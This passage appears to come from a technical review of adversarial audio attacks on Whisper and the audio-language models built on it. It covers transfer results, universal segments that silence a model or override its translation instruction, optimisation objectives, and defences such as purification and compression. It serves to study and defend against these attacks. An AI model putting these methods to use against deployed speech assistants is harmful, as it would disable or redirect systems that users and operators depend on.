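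The attack limits the change to the features but not the change to the waveform, so it can't be compared directly with other attacks by signal-to-noise ratio. The evaluation instead used a listening test, in which ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. They also transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, an important check because a vocoder could have changed the words themselves.

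On 999 LibriSpeech recordings, the attack raised Whisper small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. Whisper large had a word error rate of 52.96% on the same altered audio. The researchers also played altered versions of 100 recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way. The researchers don't name the recogniser that transcribed these smartphone recordings.

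The objective probably helps explain why this attack transferred while muting did not. The attacker can make the correct words unlikely only by altering the evidence for them in the sound, and every speech recogniser relies on much the same evidence. Features from WavLM, which describe speech at a higher level than individual samples, may steer the search towards such changes.

The shared ancestry of the Whisper models can't explain all of the effect. The same audio gave word error rates of 39.80% on a recogniser built on HuBERT and 42.12% on one built on wav2vec 2.0, neither of which descends from Whisper. Whisper large's error rate was only 11 to 13 points higher. Some of that gap may come from the shared ancestry, and some from differences in how well each model handles odd-sounding speech.

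When Liao and colleagues removed the attack loss and kept everything else, the word error rate was only 6.6%, so passing speech through WavLM and the vocoder does too little damage by itself to explain the transferred errors. They don't report testing random changes to the features of the same size as δ, so it is unclear how much of the transferred damage required optimisation on Whisper and how much any 10% change to the features would cause.

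### Fine-tuned copies of Whisper small

The same experiments give some of the most direct evidence on fine-tuned descendants. Liao and colleagues made attacks on ordinary Whisper small, then tested them on four versions of it fine-tuned by adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed recordings. They also tested the attacks on Whisper small with several methods of cleaning the audio first. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech. VMI-FGSM is a gradient-based attack designed to transfer better between models, WaveGuard transforms the audio before recognition, and AudioPure cleans it with a generative model.

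| Attack made on Whisper small | Whisper small | Four adversarially trained versions | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting segment | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

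Further training made the muting segment almost harmless, even though the architecture and vocabulary hadn't changed. Ordinary projected gradient descent also lost nearly all its effect. The feature-vocoder attack lost very little of its effect, perhaps because the training had prepared these models for faint added noise but not for rebuilt speech.

A vendor who fine-tunes Whisper for some other purpose may not get similar protection, because these versions were trained specifically to resist perturbations, as FARE was among image encoders. The missing comparison is a copy of Whisper small fine-tuned on the same recordings without any attacks, which would show whether ordinary drift is enough to stop the muting segment or whether adversarial training is needed.

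The comparison may also overstate the new attack's advantage. All the iterative attacks ran for 50 steps, while Olivier and Raj had used 200 for projected gradient descent. None of the baselines directly targeted the encoder's embedding, so the table doesn't test how well encoder-only attacks work on fine-tuned models.

### Audio-language models with a Whisper ancestor

Four of the five researchers behind the muting segment later tried the idea on audio-language models. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, they optimised new segments through the whole of Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder was initialised from Whisper large-v3. They did the same separately for Granite-Speech, whose Conformer encoder (which combines self-attention with convolution) is unrelated to Whisper.

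A 0.64-second segment, long enough for every Whisper model the researchers had tried, silenced none of Qwen2-Audio's responses. A 1.6-second segment silenced 95.5% of them, and a 3.2-second segment silenced 100%. They attribute the difference to the larger size of the models. The change of decoder could also explain it, since the new segment has to make a general-purpose language model end its answer immediately. For Granite-Speech, a 3.2-second segment worked on 98.5% of recordings when the model took the likeliest token at each step, but on only 46.0% when it compared several candidate texts.

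These segments had no limit on loudness. With the amplitude capped at 0.02, the 3.2-second segment still silenced Qwen2-Audio on 98.3% of recordings. The cap mattered much more for segments meant to silence only one language. An uncapped segment designed to silence English but not Chinese worked on 85.4% of English recordings, compared with only 18.1% for a capped one.

The paper's transfer tests change the recordings and the written instruction but not the model. The researchers made the silencing segment using an instruction to transcribe the speech. On LibriSpeech, the segment succeeded in 99.9% of cases with that instruction, 99.7% when they asked for a French translation, and 97.0% when they asked for the speaker's gender. On recordings of TED talks, the figures were 96.7%, 97.0% and 85.2%.

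Another segment made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when the instruction was to translate it into French. The model wrote English about 96% of the time, with a word error rate of 6.3%. The result was nearly the same for an instruction to translate into Chinese that the researchers hadn't used in the optimisation, so the segment's effect evidently wasn't limited to overriding one sentence.

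In each of these comparisons, the encoder and adapter give the language model the same representation of the sound, and only the text around it differs. The results therefore show that an attack can still work when the language model's instructions change, but not that it would work on a different language model. The researchers never took a segment made on Qwen2-Audio and tested it on Granite-Speech, or the reverse, and they leave attacks made without access to the weights for later work.

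Sadasivan and colleagues also tested transfer without changing the encoder, adapter or language model. They replaced Qwen2-Audio's default system instruction with a longer one that told it to act as a voice assistant and ignore background noise. The new instruction was not much of a defence. The "Hey Qwen" noise from their playback test still succeeded every time. For noise meant only to disrupt the model, they measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output. The average fell only from 14.08 to 12, still well above the 2.54 for random noise.

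Their disruptive attack is more relevant to a shared encoder than their transfer test is, because the attack needed gradients only through the encoder. It maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed embeddings, hiding a random half of the values at each step to keep the optimisation from concentrating on a few of them. The researchers used 100 four-second clips to make one perturbation, tested it on 2,000 others, and compared the model's transcripts of the perturbed clips with its transcripts of the clean ones.

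| Noise added to Qwen2-Audio's input | Word error rate | Output less predictable than 99% of clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, amplitude up to 0.01 | 21% | 5.65% |
| Optimised, amplitude up to 0.01 | 28% | 15.45% |
| Random, amplitude up to 0.1 | 21% | 17.15% |
| Optimised, amplitude up to 0.1 | 55% | 62.75% |

The optimised noise did more damage than random noise at both amplitudes, even though the attacker hadn't used the adapter or language model. At the lower amplitude, however, it added only seven points to the word error rate. The embedding in this attack has 750 vectors, so the gradients came from Qwen2-Audio's own encoder. The test therefore doesn't show what an attacker with only Whisper large-v3 could do.

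### What each test kept the same

Sorting the experiments by what changed between making the attack and testing it shows where the evidence is thin.

| Attack | Made on | Tested on | Same encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues' muting segment | Whisper tiny or medium | Three other sizes each | No |
| Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack | Whisper small | Whisper tiny and large | No |
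| Liao and colleagues' full set of attacks | Whisper small | Adversarially trained versions of Whisper small | No, but a close relative |
| *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks* | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio with other instructions | Yes, with the same language model |
| Sadasivan and colleagues' noises | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio with another system instruction | Yes, with the same language model |

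None of the five puts the same encoder into two different audio-language models, which is the situation a public encoder creates. These tests either kept the encoder, adapter and language model all the same or changed the encoder along with the model.

### An experiment with the encoder held fixed

Researchers could fill this gap with fairly little compute. They would freeze the Whisper large-v3 encoder and train six adapters on it, each connected to one of two or three open language models. SALMONN needed only 33 million trained parameters, so a university laboratory could train six such models. The researchers would make every perturbation using the encoder alone, then test it unchanged on all six models.

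Descendants with fine-tuned encoders would form a second group. Qwen2-Audio's encoder and AF-Whisper are public, but they differ from large-v3 in many ways, so the researchers should also fine-tune some copies themselves and save each one at several stages. They could then plot attack success against each copy's drift from the original, measured on both clean and perturbed recordings, to find out how much fine-tuning an attack survives. They should use ordinary fine-tuning for some copies and adversarial training for others, to separate the two effects, which the tests on Whisper small do not.

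A third group would use unrelated encoders. Qwen3-Omni's AuT is especially suitable because it shares large-v3's spectrogram settings but none of its weights. If a perturbation worked equally well on AuT and on the frozen copies of Whisper, inherited weights would not explain the transfer.

Each perturbation also needs to be compared with noise of the same loudness and spectrum, and run through the time-shift test that Zhang and colleagues used. For the feature-vocoder attack, the equivalent comparison is with a random change of the same size to WavLM's features.

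Let A₀ be the attack success rate on a reference model with the exact source encoder, A the rate on another model, and N₀ and N the rates for matched noise on the same two models. The share of the attack's effect that carries over is

$$R=\frac{A-N}{A_0-N_0}$$

Suppose a perturbation succeeds on 80% of recordings on the reference model, and noise succeeds on 5%. On a model with a fine-tuned encoder, the perturbation succeeds on 50% and noise on 10%, so R is 40/75, or 53%. If the rates on a model with AuT are 20% for the perturbation and 10% for noise, R is 10/75, or 13%. The difference of 40 percentage points between the two values of R is a rough estimate of what the attacker gains from the common ancestry.

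The test should include more than one kind of attack, because the muting segment and the feature-vocoder attack gave such different results within a single family. It would cover the main approaches by including attacks that imitate a spoken command, push the embedding away from clean speech, and optimise through one complete model. Each attack would need several independent perturbations per condition, since Raina and colleagues needed two or three random starts to find a segment that worked on some of their models.

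## Transfer between Whisper and unrelated encoders

A perturbation made on one encoder sometimes works on another that shares none of its weights. If this happened routinely, attackers wouldn't need to know which encoder a product contained, and the widespread reuse of Whisper would add little to the danger. The evidence is mixed. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacks made on other speech encoders barely affected Whisper. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations that raised error rates on every speech recogniser they tested, but they had included Whisper among the encoders they optimised against, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

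### Targeted attacks on self-supervised models

Early studies of speech recognisers found almost no transfer of targeted attacks, even between two copies of a model that differed only in the randomness of training. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found much more transfer among self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Such models usually learn to predict hidden segments of speech before learning to transcribe it.

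The researchers took 85 LibriSpeech recordings and gave each a target sentence of similar length. They optimised each perturbation on the summed losses of wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and kept the version that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec Base. During optimisation they left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and normally runs only in training. Without dropout, the perturbations fitted the surrogate models faster but did not transfer to other models.

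The success score is one minus the word error rate between the model's output and the target sentence, with a minimum of zero. A score of 50% means that about half the target's words came out right, whereas Ziv and colleagues counted a recording as a success only if it produced the whole sentence. The table gives results at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. The last column compares the output with what the speaker said and is capped at 100%.

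| Models attacked | Match with target | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two surrogates | 87–88% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Base, used to select the perturbation | 63% | 100% |
| Six others pretrained on similar unlabelled speech | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other collections of speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

To check that pretraining caused the difference, Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch. Perturbations made on pretrained versions had character-level scores of 25% to 47% on other pretrained versions, but only 7% to 11% on the networks trained from scratch. Two random sentences would score 15% to 20%.

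The researchers suggest that an attack with a precise target transfers only when the two models rely on many of the same features of the sound. Speech is redundant, so two models that learn only to transcribe may learn different cues. A model that learns to predict the sound itself has to learn more of them, so pretrained models should have more in common. A small experiment fits the first part of this explanation. When the researchers tried only to make the transcript start with the word "But", the attack transferred between five identically built recognisers 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for whole sentences in earlier work. They didn't test whether pretraining increases the overlap.

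Olivier and colleagues' full results also show that attacks carry over much better between models that share pretrained weights. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 Base made a second model, fine-tuned from the same weights on less transcribed speech, output 54% of the target words. The figure was 11% on wav2vec 2.0 Large, a separate network pretrained on the same speech, and zero on HuBERT and Data2Vec. They don't count the 54% as transfer because the two models started from the same weights, but an attacker hopes to exploit the same kind of link in a product built on Whisper. In more recent recognisers, *TransferBreaker* also reports that transfer generally depends heavily on architecture, but that attacks made on a public base model work almost as well on private fine-tuned versions as attacks made with full access to those versions.

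Whisper wasn't in the 2022 experiment. It learned from transcribed speech, so the feature-overlap hypothesis predicts that it would resist targeted attacks made on HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. Those attacks might still disrupt its transcription, though, because the four models without self-supervised pretraining still got most words wrong.

A language model may also make a targeted attack easier. Adding a simple language model, which scores short sequences of words, raised the match with the target by 8 to 17 percentage points because it corrected outputs that were close to the target into ordinary English. An audio-language model favors plausible text much more strongly, so it might also help an attacker whose target is a plausible sentence.

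### Four attacks that barely affected Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech, in which the attacker must prepare a perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. A small network takes the first one to four seconds of speech, their transcript, and a forecast of the next words from the language model Llama 3. It produces a perturbation for a three-second stretch of what follows. The researchers trained versions of the network against wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and tested them at 20 decibels.

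They then tried four attacks on Whisper small, which they hadn't used in training. Two were versions of the forecasting attack, one trained on each surrogate. The third used the actual words of the three-second stretch instead of a forecast, and the fourth was a universal perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0. The table gives word error rates averaged over twelve combinations of listening time and delay. A dash marks a combination that the paper doesn't report.

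| Attack | wav2vec 2.0 Large | HuBERT Large | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Forecasting, trained on wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Forecasting, trained on HuBERT | 8.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Actual words, trained on wav2vec 2.0 | 17.4% | – | 4.5% |
| Universal, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

The first forecasting attack kept about 48% of its effect when transferred to HuBERT (9.3 of 19.4 points) and about 2% when transferred to Whisper. The highest error rate among the 48 Whisper results was 5.31%, within about 1.5 points of the clean rate. In every case, the median recording had no errors in the three perturbed seconds.

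The researchers blame Whisper's design rather than the attacks, and offer several reasons:

- Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound. The other two models use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a character to each short frame.
- Whisper takes in a log-Mel spectrogram, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT process the raw waveform.
- Whisper's encoder can attend to clean speech on both sides of the perturbed stretch.
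- Training on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech may have made its representations less sensitive to local damage.

The paper does not test these reasons separately, and they have different implications for audio-language models. Models that reuse Whisper's encoder keep its protection if the spectrogram provides it, but not if the decoder does. In that case, a language model may still be just as good at guessing a distorted word from its context. Comparing Whisper's embeddings with and without the perturbation would show whether the encoder's output was largely unaffected or the decoder corrected for the changes, but the paper reports only transcripts.

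The four attacks are also fairly similar, since three use the same kind of generating network and all four perturb only three seconds of audio. The researchers didn't try the paper's strongest conventional baseline, projected gradient descent with the whole recording available, on Whisper. Attacks can transfer in the other direction, since the speech that Liao and colleagues rebuilt using Whisper small also misled recognisers based on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

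The researchers suggest that an attack optimised jointly on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper might do better, but leave testing this to future work. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination using a different method.

### Attacking four representations at once

Zhang and colleagues call their method T-SemAttack, for "transferable semantic attack". It makes a new perturbation for each recording by attacking four representations of the sound:

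- the embeddings of HuBERT
- the embeddings of Whisper's encoder
- the vectors inside S3Tokenizer, a speech tokeniser, before quantisation
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum that involves no learning

The attack stops short of S3Tokenizer's tokens because they change in jumps and provide no useful gradient. With the published settings, the optimisation problem is

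$$\min_{\delta}\ 100\sum_{k=1}^{4}\operatorname{CosSim}\big(f_k(x),f_k(x+\delta)\big)+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{psy}}+0.1\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here f_k is the k-th representation, and CosSim is the cosine similarity averaged over frames. The first term pushes all four representations away from those of the clean recording. The last term keeps the perturbation's total energy down, and the amplitude cap is about 0.031.

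The middle term is the psychoacoustic penalty. It divides the sound into small cells, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies, and compares the perturbation's power in each cell with an estimate of how much the speech would mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{psy}}=\sum_{t,f}\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{PSD}_{t,f}(\delta)-\Theta_{t,f}(x)\big)$$

PSD is the perturbation's power in the cell at time t and frequency f, and Θ is the masking threshold there. If the threshold is 30 units, a perturbation of 35 adds 5 to the penalty, while one of 25 adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes the optimiser to put noise where loud speech masks it. But the penalty is only one part of the total, so the perturbation can still exceed the threshold wherever that lowers the similarities enough.

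The noise is audible. The signal-to-noise ratio averages 16.3 decibels on LibriTTS, a collection of read English, and Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or street. They aim to keep the recording usable rather than to hide the perturbation. In a listening test, 20 volunteers gave four perturbed recordings an average of 3.01 out of 5 for sound quality and 4.32 for whether the words still matched the original, so people could follow the speech.

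### Results on other recognisers

Zhang and colleagues tested the perturbed recordings on nine recognisers, including commercial services from iFlytek, ByteDance and OpenAI. The relevant figure for transfer is the average word error rate on LibriTTS of the seven recognisers that the attacker had not optimised against, which is 40.6%. The headline average of 61.3% also includes the two that the attacker had optimised against, HuBERT (156.9%) and Whisper (111.4%).

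The table shows the same calculation for Seed-TTS, a benchmark with many speakers. The figures for clean speech, for Gaussian noise and in the last column are all for the seven recognisers outside the ensemble.

| Recordings | Clean | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack, headline average | T-SemAttack, seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriTTS | 2.5% | 3.6% | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Seed-TTS, English | 2.3% | 4.9% | 81.9% | 60.2% |
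| Seed-TTS, Chinese | 1.5% | 4.1% | 50.8% | 42.5% |

The Gaussian noise was slightly louder than the attack, so loudness alone can't explain the damage. The attack also did much more damage than E2E-VGuard, an earlier perturbation designed to prevent voice cloning. At 14.3 decibels, E2E-VGuard raised the average for the seven recognisers on LibriTTS to only 8.5%.

The rate varied widely between recognisers. On LibriTTS, it was 20.0% for ByteDance's Doubao and 63.6% for VibeVoice-ASR, an open model. On the Chinese recordings, it was 6.3% for Doubao and 144.6% for VibeVoice. Without VibeVoice, the Chinese average would be 25.5%.

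Word error rates above 100% usually come from invented text. In one example, the speaker says ten words about roaming around a park, and Whisper's transcript mentions the Olympics and a "free world home" before repeating the same question three times, which gives a word error rate of 250%. Averages that include such cases partly reflect how much text a model generates after its transcript stops matching the speech.

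### Whisper's descendants and the other models

Zhang and colleagues also tested four audio-language models but don't say which have encoders derived from Whisper. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 do, Qwen3-Omni doesn't, and Google hasn't disclosed which encoder Gemini 3 Flash uses.

Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on LibriTTS rose from 2.98% to 97.28%, which is among the most extreme results. The average over eleven combinations of model and dataset was 58.3%. The text quotes three of the eleven individually, all at 79% or above, so the other eight must average about 48%.

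Zhang and colleagues then gave the models 100 question-answering examples from AIR-Bench, a benchmark for audio-language models, and had another language model rate the answers, with higher scores for better answers.

| Model | Encoder | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Descends from Whisper | 6.63 | 4.58 | 2.05 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Descends from Whisper | 8.14 | 6.20 | 1.94 |
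| Qwen3-Omni | Trained from scratch | 7.73 | 5.23 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |
| Average | | 7.58 | 5.48 | 2.10 |

The scores give no sign that descending from Whisper made a model more vulnerable. Whisper's two descendants lost 2.0 points on average, while Qwen3-Omni lost 2.5. The descendants should have lost the most if inherited weights were the main reason for the damage. With 100 examples and one judge, however, the differences may be due to chance. The researchers also report no scores for Gaussian noise, so part of each drop may be an effect that any audible sound would have.

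Transcription results weakly suggest the opposite. Qwen3-ASR, whose encoder comes from the same training programme as Qwen3-Omni's, had a word error rate of 27.4% on LibriTTS, compared with 97.3% for Qwen2-Audio. But Qwen3-ASR is a dedicated speech recogniser, whereas Qwen2-Audio can also converse and may reply to garbled speech instead of transcribing it. On the Chinese recordings, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Qwen2-Audio, with an error rate of 81.3% compared with 79.3%.

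Calling these models unseen also slightly overstates how well the attack transfers, at least for Whisper's two descendants. The ensemble included a close relative of their encoders, so they resemble fine-tuned copies more than unrelated targets. Among the audio-language models, Qwen3-Omni is the clearest test of transfer to an unrelated encoder, and its drop in answer quality suggests that such transfer occurs.

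### A direction that the encoders share

To explain the transfer, Zhang and colleagues looked for a change to the recording that would disturb all the surrogates at once. They computed each surrogate's gradient for the same recording, scaled it to length one, and used singular value decomposition to find the direction that the gradients had most in common:

$$v=\underset{\lVert v\rVert_2=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_k\big(\hat g_k\cdot v\big)^2$$

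Here ĝ_k is the scaled gradient of surrogate k. The sum would be 4 if all four gradients were identical and at most 1 if they were all at right angles, in which case v would be no more "shared" than any single gradient. Two random directions in a 30-second recording have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.0014, so even a cosine of 0.05 between two gradients would be far above chance.

On 30 recordings, HuBERT's word error rate was 155.0% under a perturbation restricted to the shared direction, 191.6% under the full attack, and 26.4% under an attack using only what was left after removing the shared direction. One direction per round of optimisation is therefore enough to cause most of the damage to HuBERT.

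However, HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so its gradient helped determine v. If that gradient had a large influence on v, a perturbation along v would harm HuBERT even if no other encoder was sensitive to it. A test on a recogniser outside the ensemble, or with v computed from the other three surrogates, would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues note that each component's contribution depends on the target model.

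They also propose that the encoders share vulnerabilities because they all take Mel spectrograms as input. This can't be the whole explanation, since HuBERT processes the raw waveform. It could still account for transfer between Whisper and Qwen3-Omni, whose encoders use the same spectrogram settings.

Measurements inside S3Tokenizer give this idea some support. The perturbation amounted to 15% of the recording's amplitude but changed the Mel spectrogram by 77% of its size and the encoder's output by 152%. The relative change therefore grew about fivefold in the spectrogram calculation, which is fixed and uses no learned weights, and about twofold in the encoder. If the spectrogram is logarithmic, as Whisper's is, faint noise can greatly change its quiet cells. Adding 99 units of power to a cell that holds 1 raises its base-10 logarithm by 2, but adding them to a cell that holds 10,000 raises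 it by only 0.004. However, ordinary noise would also fill the quiet cells, and Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figures for it.

### How far the embeddings moved

The attack changed HuBERT's embeddings much more than Whisper's. The cosine similarity between clean and perturbed speech fell from 0.881 at HuBERT's input layer to 0.079 at its last layer. Whisper's embeddings changed little in the early layers, and the similarity was still 0.854 at the last layer, yet its word error rate on LibriTTS was above 100%.

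The similarity of 0.854 reported by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show that Whisper's encoder resisted the attack, because they don't report which vectors they averaged or how similar two unrelated clean recordings are. Whisper may give all recordings fairly similar embeddings. If a common component made up 85% of each vector's squared length, replacing everything else would still leave a similarity of 0.85. Padding could also raise the similarity. Five seconds of speech fill about 250 of Whisper's 1,500 vectors. If the other 1,250 stayed the same and the average included them, an overall similarity of 0.854 would mean a similarity of only 0.12 during the speech.

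They also compared the attention patterns in Qwen2-Audio's language model with and without the perturbation. The changes were largest in the middle and upper layers, especially near the start and end of the audio and where the answer begins. They interpret this as the model relying less on the sound and more on the text. The comparison covers one failure on a single recording, so it can't establish a general mechanism.

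### Why the ensemble hides the cause

T-SemAttack produces one perturbation from the sum of four losses, so its results can't show which surrogate made the attack work on a given model. The attack might have worked on Qwen2-Audio because the model's encoder descends from Whisper, or because the model is sensitive to the same changes as HuBERT or S3Tokenizer.

The similarities suggest that Whisper's contribution may have been small. Starting from 1, similarity fell by 1.248 for S3Tokenizer, 0.921 for HuBERT and 0.146 for Whisper. S3Tokenizer's average of −0.248 corresponds to an angle of more than 90 degrees. If these figures come from comparable recordings, Whisper accounts for about 6% of the combined fall. This share doesn't measure Whisper's influence on other models, because a small change in its embeddings is evidently associated with many errors.

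The paper's ablation tests don't show whether the inherited Whisper encoder explains the attack's success. Zhang and colleagues removed all four similarity terms together, which made the attack almost harmless, and separately removed the limits on audibility, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio to 8.5 decibels. They don't report removing one surrogate at a time or using one alone. The most useful test would leave out only Whisper. If the attack then weakened much more against Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 than against Qwen3-Omni, the inherited encoder would be a likely cause. If the attack stayed as effective against all three, the encoder would not be a likely cause.

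*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for a related task, fooling detectors of computer-generated singing. Attacks that used two sizes of WavLM as surrogates transferred poorly to a detector built on a different encoder. The best pair combined WavLM with a version of wav2vec, which was pretrained on a different task, and adding a third model made almost no difference. If the same is true of T-SemAttack, one or two of its four surrogates may contribute very little, and Whisper could be one of them.

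## Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

A company that builds on Whisper may be unable to retrain the encoder, or unwilling to risk its accuracy. It can still clean recordings before they reach the encoder, look for signs of manipulation, or correct the vectors inside the model. How well these defences work depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them. If the company applies a transformation g to every recording, an attacker who knows g can optimise δ using E(g(x + δ)) instead of E(x + δ). Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A defence may stop non-adaptive attacks only because their perturbations are fragile.

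### Filters and denoisers

Zhang and colleagues tested T-SemAttack, which disturbs several speech representations at once, against nine defences on English recordings from Seed-TTS. They tested Gaussian noise the same way, which helps separate the damage done by the attack from that done by the defence. The table gives word error rates, and its undefended rows come from their main experiment on the same dataset.

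| Recogniser | Defence | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | None | 1.3% | 125.9% |
| Whisper | Denoiser | 3.0% | 96.8% |
| Whisper | DeepFilterNet3 | 2.5% | 114.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Denoiser | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | DeepFilterNet3 | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Rebuilding from a Mel spectrogram | 6.6% | 59.0% |
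| VibeVoice-ASR | Coarser quantisation | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Diffusion purification (AudioPure) | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Change of speed | 57.5% | 89.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Change of pitch | 3.7% | 70.6% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Band-pass filter | 20.3% | 71.1% |

Denoiser and DeepFilterNet3, two neural networks trained to separate speech from noise, removed more than half of the errors on VibeVoice but left Whisper's transcripts useless under attack. Resampling the audio to between 8,000 and 12,000 samples per second and back discards everything above 4 to 6 kilohertz. The error rate was still 55.8%, so much of the damage must come from frequencies that speech also occupies.

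Some of these defences are unusable because they cause too many errors on their own, as the Gaussian column shows. Changing the speed by up to 20% gave an error rate of 57.5% without any attack. The band-pass filter keeps only one band, centred on a random frequency, which can remove most of the speech.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report results on clean speech under the same defences. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) measured how a different denoiser affected Qwen2-Audio's transcription. It raised the word error rate from 2.64% to 3.40% on LibriSpeech's easier test set and from 5.25% to 6.80% on the harder one.

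Zhang and colleagues call these defences adaptive, but the attack's objective includes none of them, so the attacker hadn't adapted. Simple filters do far worse against an attacker who has adapted to them. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter on a classifier of spoken digits. With each filter, accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 99% or 100%. After 100 rounds of projected gradient descent through the filter, with an amplitude cap of only 0.002, accuracy was 1%, the same as with no defence.

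### Lossy compression

Codecs such as MP3 and Opus save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and this often removes a faint perturbation too. Many services already compress audio, so the defence may require no extra step. Several attacks fail under compression. Sadasivan and colleagues found that EnCodec, a neural codec, almost completely stopped their adversarial noises from working. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which describes an attack that keeps a speech model talking, also found that compression weakened the attack, but warned that attackers could allow for compression in advance.

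In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) built an attack whose perturbation survives in the part of the sound that a codec preserves. The attack remained effective after compression on three audio-language models, even with codecs they hadn't used in the optimisation. They conclude that lossy compression is not a reliable defence. The attacker had full access to the target models, so the study doesn't show whether encoder-only attacks can survive compression equally well.

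In their comparison with earlier work, Roh and colleagues seem to misclassify the attack by Ziv and colleagues, describing it as altering vectors inside the deployed model, where compression couldn't affect it. But Ziv and colleagues add their perturbation to the recording, so a codec would act on it as it does on any other sound. The comparison includes no test of that attack under compression.

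### Rebuilding speech with a diffusion model

*De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of perturbations meant to prevent voice cloning, distinguishes transformations such as filtering from methods that reconstruct clean audio, and judges the first kind easy to use but ineffective. AudioPure, the defence that Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed, is of the second kind. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound step by step. The defender first adds random noise z to the suspect recording:

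$$x_{\mathrm{noisy}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;x_{\mathrm{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z$$

The number ᾱ starts at 1 and falls with each step of added noise. The diffusion model then runs the same number of steps in reverse to remove the noise. Enough noise masks the perturbation, and the model fills in the lost detail with what speech usually sounds like, but too much noise masks the words as well. The table shows this trade-off as the percentage of spoken digits recognised correctly under an attacker who computed gradients through the purifier for ten rounds.

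| Amplitude cap | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

With three steps, accuracy on clean recordings fell from 100% to 97%. At the lowest cap, accuracy was still 84% after 100 rounds of attack, and letting the attacker average gradients over several random draws of the noise made little difference. The filters did much worse against the same kind of attacker. But the defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the perturbation is. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) varies the strength of purification for each recording, but for detecting fake voices, not for recognising speech.

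Wu, Wang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to obtain a guarantee that holds against any attacker. The method classifies many noisy copies of a recording (they used 100,000) and takes a vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain total size can change it. Their attacks with a cap of 0.002 per sample correspond to a total size of about 0.25 on a one-second clip, since 0.002 × √16,000 = 0.253. They could guarantee a correct answer for 40% of the digits at that size, and for 13% at 1.5, the largest size they list. The cap of 0.02 that Ziv and colleagues used allows a larger total, 2.5 over one second. The guarantee also covers only a choice among ten digits, which is a much simpler output than a transcript or a conversation.

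AudioPure was the best defence against T-SemAttack, with an average error rate of 21.6% on VibeVoice and 91.7% on the worst recording. Recordings with Gaussian noise had an error rate of 8.7% after the same treatment, more than double their rate without it. Zhang and colleagues report no result for AudioPure on Whisper.

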